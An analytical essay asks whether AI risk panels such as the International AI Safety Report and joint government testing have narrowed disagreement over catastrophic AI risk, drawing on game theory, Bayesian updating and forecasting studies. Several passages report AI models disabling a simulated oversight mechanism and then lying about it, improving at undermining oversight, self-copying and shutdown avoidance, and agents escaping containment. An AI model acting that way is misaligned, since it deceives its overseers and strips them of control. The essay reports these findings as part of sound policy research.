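# Have AI scientific panels and joint testing narrowed disagreement about AI risk?

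## The bodies, the gap in risk estimates, and how a change of belief would show

Governments and the companies that build advanced AI disagree widely about how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe, such as an attack using a biological weapon built with AI's help, or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Since 2023 governments have set up scientific panels and testing institutes that are meant to give them all the same evidence. It is hard to tell whether the evidence has brought their views closer, partly because governments rarely say what they believe.

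The International AI Safety Report (the Report) surveys research on what general-purpose AI can do, the dangers it poses and possible ways to manage them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to review it. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The Report recommends no policies, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

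The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) describes itself as the first global scientific body on AI. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts in February 2026. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026.

The Network is a group of government institutes that test AI models together. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

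Britain's member is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In the institute's 2023 founding paper, the UK government said it hoped the institute's work would move discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical" and towards the empirical.

The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* by NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the centre. That title is the centre's newest name, though NIST's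 pages still use CAISI in places.

### Risk estimates and the gap between them

A risk estimate is an actor's belief about how likely a given AI harm is, stated as a number or in words. Most numerical estimates come from individual experts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the largest scale, depending on the question. An older survey's figure for a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Estimates in words are vaguer. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly", with some experts finding the idea implausible and others thinking it could end in human extinction.

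A risk-belief gap is the difference between two actors' risk estimates for the same harm. The 5% and the 31% above are answers to different questions, so the difference between them is not a risk-belief gap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a theoretical study of the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, contains a less obvious case, in which competitors invest different amounts in safety research and their systems therefore differ in how dangerous they are. A developer that rates its own model as safe and a rival's as dangerous could then be right about both, and the rival might agree.

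The gap matters because an actor that sees little danger does little to prevent it, and others may hold back only if that actor does too. Roussel and colleagues model a version of this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and if the AI gets out of control, both states suffer a loss of C on the same scale. The chance of that happening is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make pausing worthwhile when C is above about 1.6 if the rival also pauses, or above about 8.9 if the rival races. Between those values,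 each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same.

In this model both states see the danger alike, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. The formulas are easy to turn round, though. Fix C at 5, keep the speed that a state gains by racing as it was, and give each state its own estimate r of the chance that a reckless win ends in catastrophe. Pausing beside a rival that also pauses is then worthwhile when

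r × (1 + C) ≥ 0.39

which means when r is above about 6.5%. The left side is what a state expects to lose by winning recklessly (the prize itself, plus the cost C), and 0.39 is what the extra speed is worth. If the rival races, the bar rises to about 22%.

If a cautious state estimates the risk at 10% and a sceptical state estimates it at 2%, the lower estimate leads both to race. The sceptical state is below both thresholds, so it races whatever its rival does. The cautious state would pause if its rival did, but its 10% estimate is below the 22% needed to pause against a racing rival.

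Real governments can do more than race or pause. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), another theoretical study, each player decides how much to invest in safety, and that decision depends on how much they think safety costs. A player who thinks safety is cheap concludes that a smaller investment will keep the risk down. Two governments could therefore agree on how dangerous an unprotected system would be and still invest very different amounts in safety.

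### Belief, stated position, policy and weight

What governments say and do is a poor guide to their estimates of AI risk. An actor's stated position (what it says or signs) may differ from what it believes, and its policy (what it does) may differ from both. Two actors can also agree on the facts but disagree about how much weight to give them.

The US government's vocabulary shows how a stated position can differ from belief. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The US Department of Commerce said the new term better described the technology's promise and rapid progress. We should not infer that officials believe every commercial chatbot is superintelligent, although official documents now describe them that way if read literally.

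The renaming of the American institute in 2025 is a good example of how a stated position can change more than policy does. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, saw the new name as a shift away from the term "safety" and towards rapid development, but reported that the institute's main role looked more or less the same. It would still evaluate what AI systems can do and where they are vulnerable.

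Belief and policy can also diverge. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies kept building more capable systems. They may not have meant it, or they may have been like the cautious state in the example above, which sincerely believes in a 10% chance of catastrophe but races anyway because stopping alone looks worse. Their conduct alone can't show which explanation is correct.

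In the opening pages of the Report's 2026 edition, two ministers introduce the same findings and dispute none of them, but they differ over which problems deserve attention first. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, wrote that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and enable adoption, and hoped for "security, opportunity and growth". Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, tied safety to inclusion and the readiness of institutions, and called fair access to computing power and data essential. More data on what models can do would not obviously change either minister's priorities.

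Weight can also mean how far a fact should move an estimate. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in the relevant areas. Experts who accept both statements can still disagree about whether loss of control is far-fetched or a serious prospect. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

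### What the same evidence does to two different estimates

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, puts a number on weight in this second sense. It is simplest to state in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. An estimate of 10% means a 10% chance for and a 90% chance against, or odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

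The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory finding that could bear on the claim that AI systems will one day escape human control. Researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. An official might think this finding had an 80% chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 80 divided by 20, or 4, which would raise odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%) to 4 to 9 (about 31%). A second official might object that the instruction practically asked for this behaviour, so the finding was equally likely whether the claim is true or false. That official's ratio is 1, so the estimate doesn't change, even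 though the two officials agree about what happened in the laboratory.

Suppose instead that both sides accept the same ratio. The table uses the cautious state and the sceptical state from the earlier example. The ratios are invented for illustration, and each row starts again from 10% and 2%.

| Likelihood ratio both accept | Cautious state | Sceptical state | Gap in percentage points | Cautious odds divided by sceptical odds |
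|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 10% | 2% | 8 | 5.4 |
| 4 (moderately alarming) | 31% | 7.5% | 23 | 5.4 |
| 400 (overwhelming) | 98% | 89% | 9 | 5.4 |
| 1/4 (moderately reassuring) | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2 | 5.4 |

Both states revise their estimates each time there is evidence, but the ratio in the last column stays the same because both odds are multiplied by the same amount. Evidence therefore can't close the gap in odds between two actors who agree on how strong it is. For the gap to close, the sceptical side would have to find alarming evidence stronger than the cautious side does, or one side would have to reconsider its starting estimate.

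Measured in percentage points, the gap nearly triples after moderately alarming evidence and returns to roughly its original size after overwhelming evidence. Reassuring evidence shrinks it because both estimates move towards zero. Anyone who claims that a panel has narrowed or widened disagreement needs to say which measure they are using.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 also moves both states from racing to pausing. The cautious state, now at 31%, is above the 22% bar and pauses whatever its rival does. The sceptical state, at 7.5%, is just above the 6.5% bar, so it pauses too. Real governments won't have bars in such convenient places, and few of them think in numbers like these. Still, the example shows that shared evidence can change what states do without narrowing their disagreement, though people often expect the two to go together.

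### The traces a change of belief could leave

Almost no government publishes a probability for any AI catastrophe, so most of the evidence about what governments believe is indirect. By Bayes' rule, a budget or a signature is good evidence of a changed belief only if it would have been much less likely had the belief stayed the same.

Where they exist, published probabilities are the most direct evidence of a change of belief, but they can also shift for other reasons. A survey's question or respondents may change between rounds, and a company may choose its figure with customers, investors and regulators in mind.

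Official risk assessments are even less direct evidence of what people believe. They include national risk registers and the advice that institutes give to ministers, such as the AI Security Institute's (2026) letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, which his office published on 30 November 2026. Governments choose when to publish such advice, and may time it to support a policy they have already settled on. An institute's mandate also limits what it will assess. NIST describes CAISI's national security tests as focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". If CAISI publishes nothing on loss of control, that focus is enough to explain why, and the silence is not evidence that anyone in Washington thinks the risk is low.

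Silence is a wider problem in the American case. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that the White House had also not released the voluntary framework for testing advanced models that it finalised in August. US officials may have raised or lowered their risk estimates a good deal over this period, but outsiders would have had little way to tell.

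A change of belief might also show when a test result triggers new safeguards. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after pre-deployment testing (tests before public release) could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. These safeguards are better evidence than most because they followed from a particular test result. But a company can add safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, without thinking an attack any more likely than it did the year before. A company that feared lawsuits or wanted to match a competitor would also add the same safeguards.

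Spending is harder to interpret because governments rarely spend on AI safety alone. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package to unlock the opportunities of AI around the country, scale up British AI firms and keep the UK safe from threats. Only the last aim has much to do with a risk estimate, and the threats could be hostile states and criminals. A safety budget may also grow only because the whole AI budget is growing.

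Treaty positions and the declarations and institutes that come out of summits are the evidence people cite most readily. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, and they cite the US executive order on AI safety of October 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain the following month, and the safety institutes that followed. (Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe.) These are weak evidence of what states believe. A state may sign a declaration to please the host or to get a seat where standards will be written, and signing is easy when the declaration imposes no obligations. A state may also refuse a treaty that it would like to see work, because it cannot check whether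 its rivals comply.

The same method gives the opposite answer when applied to later events. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, and the British one replaced it with "security". The Network dropped the word too. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release from December 2025, attributed this change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CAISI's tasks now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If founding institutes showed that fear was rising, these changes should show that it is falling. Founding an institute takes more commitment than renaming one, so the two sets of events don't cancel out, but neither is strong evidence about anyone's estimate of the risk.

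Even when a trace reflects a real change of belief, something other than a panel or a joint test may have caused it. Officials who read the Report in February 2026 could also read about criminals and state-linked hackers using AI in cyberattacks, and could try the newest models themselves. A document that cites a panel's finding as the reason for a decision would be some evidence that the finding caused the change, as would a change that came soon after the finding and before other news. Comparing governments that take part in these bodies with governments that stay out is of limited use, because the ones that joined may well have been more worried to begin with.

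## Three views on whether shared evidence changes minds

Whether shared evidence can narrow governments' disagreement about AI risk depends on why they disagree. If they disagree because they don't know enough, an assessment they all trust should bring their estimates closer. Some observers think governments rarely change their minds until an incident occurs or someone demonstrates a danger to them. Others think a government's interests and loyalties determine which evidence it takes seriously.

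### A trusted assessment brings estimates together

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took the hopeful view when the UN Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. "The science is here," he told reporters, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). "We can no longer say we did not know." Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Panel, said at the launch that policymakers had to understand AI systems to act effectively, and that the panel gave them a shared scientific foundation. Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, called the panel's findings about who gains and loses from AI "impossible to set aside" in UN News' *‘The science is here’*.

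None of them promised that governments' risk estimates would converge. The argument for expecting this comes from political science, particularly Haas (1992), *Introduction*, which opens a special issue on expertise and international cooperation. The essay is about epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in some field. Members share certain values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical approach to their field's problems.

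In the process Haas describes, a government facing a complicated technical problem, such as a suspected threat to the ozone layer, may not know what its own interests are. It needs an account of how the problem works and what each course of action would probably lead to, which it can't get from raw data or guesses about what other states intend, so it turns to experts. If the same network of experts advises several governments, those governments come to see the problem in the same way. Some of the experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their account becomes routine and can remain in use after the original worry has faded.

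Shared evidence can narrow the dispute over AI risk only if that dispute is largely about facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) suggests that it is. The study uses an algorithm to map the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and finds that they differ mainly over causes and forecasts, and less over moral questions.

The experts also have to agree with one another, and this is a bigger problem. Members of an epistemic community share causal beliefs by definition, whereas the Report states only that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly. Haas accepts that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. A panel that reports such a split may leave ministers free to pick the expert they prefer.

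The most encouraging precedent comes from the Cold War. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that a community of American experts played a key role in creating an international understanding of nuclear arms control. There had been no nuclear war to learn from, so leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and models. Loss of control over AI presents a similar difficulty, since people want to settle the disagreement before it happens. But two rivals can adopt arms control without agreeing on how likely war is.

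Case studies like this one can show that experts sometimes matter, but not how often. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the research had developed little since 1992 and consisted mostly of single cases about groups of scientists. In Haas's own collection, G. John Ikenberry studied the economic settlement that Britain and the United States reached after the Second World War. He found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict, which hardly describes advanced AI.

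Proposals for an "IPCC for AI" would put this view into practice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research on global warming, and representatives of 195 governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) considered how far AI could follow that model. They say shared scientific understanding was necessary for past progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but that it doesn't guarantee cooperation, so governments could see the same danger and still do nothing about it.

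Pouget and colleagues also thought no single body could do the job. Involving every government makes an assessment slow (the climate panel takes five to seven years for each one), and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest data, which AI companies hold. They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would write a broad report every few years with help from governments, on the theory that officials who negotiate a text get to know one another and become more willing to act on it. Independent scientists would write a narrower report every year on risks from the most advanced systems. The Network, the OECD or the International Science Council might host the annual report.

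Two such reports now exist, though they don't follow the plan closely. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces the idea of a UN panel from an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in 2023, through the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, to the August 2025 resolution. The resulting panel consists of independent experts. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the content on risk and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

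### Governments move after events and demonstrations

Haas also supports a less hopeful view. He writes that decision-makers don't always realise how little they understand, and that it "often takes a crisis or shock" to break institutional habits and make them consult experts. After a shock, leaders can't be sure who their allies are or which strategy will keep them in power, and their usual procedures may stop working. They are then more open to advice they could have had years earlier.

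Those who doubt the value of reports add that most readers of a document about AI risk already take the subject seriously. Kestin and Soares (2026) offer some evidence on this in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey of the audience at a Harvard event where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Before the talk, the median respondent already put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at around 50%, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were given the same statement in 2024.

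The talk changed minds, mostly those of newcomers. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The two groups had started with similar estimates, and hearing the same case moved them apart. The study was small, its participants were volunteers whom one of its two authors had just spent an hour trying to convince, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Still, many ministers probably know about as much as the newcomers did, which counts against the idea that arguments only reach people who already agree with them.

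A Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) provides better support for the importance of events. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked them how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half.

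The most likely cause is that both groups watched AI improve over those months, although the survey can't rule out that they also read the same reports or each other's forecasts. A large impact also isn't necessarily a dangerous one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes its next survey, which did ask about danger. Some respondents cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. Two days after that survey closed, the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, as part of a policy change that fits this view well.

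An event could also narrow a disagreement that a report does not. Suppose a sceptical government gives almost no weight to theoretical arguments but a lot to a working demonstration, while a worried government already expects the demonstration. When it happens, the sceptical government changes its view more, and the two move closer together. On this view, joint tests should narrow disagreement more than panels do, because a test can itself demonstrate a danger. The effect may be limited to the danger tested, however, since a government that watches an AI system break into a computer network learns a lot about cyberattacks but perhaps very little about biological weapons.

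### Interests and loyalties decide which evidence counts

Governments consider where evidence came from when they weigh it. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) explain why in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, using an imaginary case. At first, one scientist advises one decision-maker, and the advice is useful only if it bears on a choice the decision-maker faces. Then a second scientist gives conflicting advice, so the decision-maker must judge whom to believe. Finally, a second decision-maker joins, and the two must consider whether the process has treated both fairly.

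Cash and colleagues call the three qualities salience, credibility and legitimacy. Salience is how relevant information is to someone's decisions. Credibility is whether it seems scientifically sound, and legitimacy is whether the process behind it seems unbiased and respectful of different parties' concerns. Each audience judges these qualities for itself, so people in London may consider a report legitimate when people in Beijing do not. An assessment needs enough of each quality with every audience it hopes to influence, and it can fail if it falls short on one. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on salience because it addressed questions that were of little interest to the governments it was meant for. In the climate panel's early years, participants from developing countries questioned its legitimacy because it included so few of their scientists.

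Improving one quality can damage another. Inviting officials to help choose the questions makes an assessment more relevant, but it can also make the science look political. Keeping officials out can make the assessment less relevant. A shorter version of the argument, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they strengthen all three qualities at once.

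Pouget and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the first edition of the Report, writing that scientific rigour "by itself, is insufficient" to win political acceptance. Britain had set the rules alone, and only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part. The focus on risk could also frustrate governments more worried about missing out on the technology, including China and France. Ireland's representative had already objected to the tone of the interim version.

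Discounting a panel one distrusts can be reasonable. If a government expects a panel to warn of danger whatever the facts are, it should treat the warning as nearly worthless evidence (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Most officials can't check the science themselves, and Cash and colleagues note that people in that position judge it by who took part and which organisations stood behind it. They are also readier to accept information that others have accepted. Endorsement by a few important governments could therefore help a panel persuade others, and without it the panel could struggle to gain acceptance.

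Even if governments consider the process legitimate, their interests may keep them from accepting its findings. Haas describes a school of thought that holds that leaders listen only to technical advice that serves goals they already have. A government that is counting on AI for growth or military advantage has a motive to find fault with any alarming assessment, and complaining about the process is an easy way to do so. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether such a complaint is sincere. Interests may also affect only what officials say, so that they privately accept a finding they publicly dismiss.

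The evidence for this view comes from fields other than AI. Cash and colleagues studied water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, where the parties often quarrel but are seldom military rivals. The view is also easy to make unfalsifiable. If the only sign that a government regards a panel as illegitimate is that it ignored the panel's findings, then legitimacy can't explain why it ignored them. A proper test would need to establish what the government thought of the panel before the findings came out.

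### An experiment in persuasion

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far careful discussion alone could close a gap in estimates of AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the method adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 experts in the field who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

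The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read material making the case for concern before they began. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. People from opposite sides met on video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise each other's views. They also debated on an online forum and searched for questions whose answers might change their minds.

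The table shows the estimates before and after. Its last two columns measure the gap in the two ways used in the earlier example of the cautious and sceptical states.

| | Sceptics | Worried group | Gap in percentage points | Worried odds divided by sceptical odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 333 |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 208 |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% | 27.9 | 73 |
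| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% | 23.3 | 68 |

The medians moved towards each other, but the means are less encouraging because the sceptics' average fell. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they were reassured that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the recent release of GPT-4, which had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments. One of the three cut an estimate of 60% to 30% partly for this reason. If governments behave in the same way, action by sceptical governments could reassure worried ones and narrow a gap, even if the sceptics never raise their own estimates.

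Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. The two groups also largely agreed on how capable AI would become, and both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed over how soon AI would overtake humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

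The participants' forecasts suggested that evidence that could arrive by 2030 would settle little of this disagreement. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would discover that an AI model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By their forecasts, learning the answer would on average reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. That average includes the chance that testers find nothing, and an alarming result would have a larger effect. To illustrate how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic whose forecast would rise from 1% to 3.4% on one answer or fall to 0.4% on the other. The rise corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.5.

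The experiment supports parts of all three views. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said real demonstrations would persuade them, as the events view predicts. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people assume that a trusted colleague who has changed position must have seen good evidence, although a wish to fit in could have the same effect.

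The result is a setback for the hopeful view. The participants had time and patient moderators, and they faced no pressure from elections or rival states. If estimates barely converge under those conditions, a report that a minister skims seems unlikely to do better. But the organisers had chosen people who already held strong and opposite opinions, while Haas's argument is about officials who don't yet know what to think. The participants also had no authoritative assessment to defer to. And there was no comparison group, so the discussions may not have caused even the small changes that occurred.

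Disagreement this persistent also occurs in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment in full, but a workshop in July 2025 had a similar aim. It brought together people from both sides of a well-known argument. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that it will spread gradually, as electricity did. Over two days, the participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended,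 and that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors in. They still disagreed "wildly" about the long run.

Their agreement on policy matters because governments decide on rules far more often than on probabilities. Some sceptics in the 2023 experiment made the same point, saying that a 1% risk was already high. One thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

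Agreement about the near term makes it harder to learn who is right about the long term. An earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022, found a similar split between experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-range questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done equally well overall on these questions, so neither has much reason to defer to the other because of its record.

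### Questions that separate the views

What governments have done since 2023 is a better guide to how they respond to shared evidence than the behavior of forecasters. The three views lead to different expectations on several points, which the governments' record can help settle.

| Question | If a trusted assessment works | If events drive change | If interests and loyalties filter evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
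| When do governments change course? | After major findings, even in quiet periods | After incidents and demonstrations | When their interests shift or their allies move |
| Do joint tests persuade more than reports? | Only if they add new facts | Yes, when they reveal a danger | Mainly among governments that helped run them |
| Do governments accept a rival's test results? | Yes, if the methods are sound | Yes, if they can see or repeat the demonstration | Rarely, however good the methods |
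| Do developers that see the same results reach similar risk estimates? | Broadly, yes | Yes, once the results are dramatic enough | No, their estimates follow their commercial positions |
| Does a say in how a panel works make a government readier to accept its findings? | Somewhat, because its officials learn more | Hardly at all | Yes, a great deal |

The hardest case to interpret is a government that changes its policy after an incident and cites a panel's findings as the reason. Supporters of panels could say the findings helped officials understand the incident, while doubters could say officials had already decided and wanted a respectable source to cite. It would help to know whether officials consulted the findings before deciding, and whether governments without such advice reacted to the same incident in the same way.

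## The International AI Safety Report and the governments behind it

The Report is older than the UN Panel and the Network, so it has the longest record to check. Three editions have appeared since 2023. The same governments have supported them, with one important exception.

### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

The Report began at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, 29 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed to support a review of research on the most advanced AI models. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which announced the plan, limited the review to summarising existing research, without making policy recommendations. Britain chose Bengio as Chair and provided the staff.

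The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris.

The January edition was out of date before it was published. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and soon afterwards OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note under his own name, asking readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the text was written. In late 2025 the team published two shorter "key updates" between editions, the first in October.

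The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before a summit in Delhi. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work. The Report therefore concentrates on the subjects with the least evidence and the most disagreement.

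### Who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the first two publications, gives the Chair, Bengio, the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the members can't agree, the Chair decides, and anyone who still disagrees may have a dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix.

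Only one member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used the appendix in 2024. He complained about the negative tone and asked for more on human rights and on AI's effects on education and democracy. The two full editions have no such appendix. The nominees may have been satisfied with later drafts, or they may have seen little point in dissenting from a text that didn't commit their governments to anything.

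More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists, senior advisers, companies and campaign groups commented on drafts. The contributors hold a wide range of views. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers. Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but they reviewed both later editions.

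The Chair's own views are stronger than the Report's. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio said that AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks on their own, and called the threat unprecedented. The Report's February edition was much calmer in tone and described long periods of autonomous operation as not yet feasible. Events in the seven months between the two explain some of the difference. A government that suspected Bengio of alarmism could still point out that he has final say over the text, though the best answer to that suspicion is that sceptics helped to write the Report.

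### What "backed by" means

A government that backs the International AI Safety Report has only nominated someone to advise on it. Governments don't approve the Report's text, although they do approve the UN climate panel's summaries, so they can easily disown the findings later.

Official publicity has sometimes implied stronger government support. A UK government press release in May 2024 described the interim edition as "supported by over 30 nations". The launch announcement for the second edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), more precisely attributed the backing to a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

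For the 2025 edition, the European Union nominated an official from its AI Office and the United States nominated one from the Commerce Department. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan nominated a Sony executive. An official's participation may be some evidence of a ministry's views, but a professor's or an executive's is much weaker evidence.

Backing is therefore cheap and, like a signature on a summit declaration, weak evidence of belief.

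### How the findings changed

The table compares the two full editions on three contested risks.

| Question | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is loss of control? | Opinion "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, some think it likely, and some see a modest chance that deserves attention | Opinion "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention |
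| Could current systems escape control? | No, though they have "rudimentary" versions of some of the abilities needed | No, though they show "early signs" of those abilities and have become better at planning and undermining oversight |
| Could AI help novices make biological weapons? | Models can write better plans than experts, but their practical value to novices is uncertain | Several developers could not rule it out, and evidence of practical help is mixed |
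| Are attackers using AI in cyberattacks? | State-sponsored groups are exploring it as a way to survey targets | Criminals and state-linked groups are using it in their operations |

The wording on how likely loss of control is barely changed between editions. The later edition no longer lists the experts who thought it likely as a separate group, but neither edition counts how many experts hold each view, so readers can't tell whether opinion shifted or the writers shortened a sentence.

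The 2026 International AI Safety Report also dropped a useful statement from the 2025 edition. The earlier edition said that if AI progressed extremely rapidly, nobody could rule out that it would gain the abilities needed for loss of control within several years, and that slower progress made this unlikely. A minister could have used that to work out which forecast mattered. The matching passage in the 2026 edition says only that the timing is uncertain.

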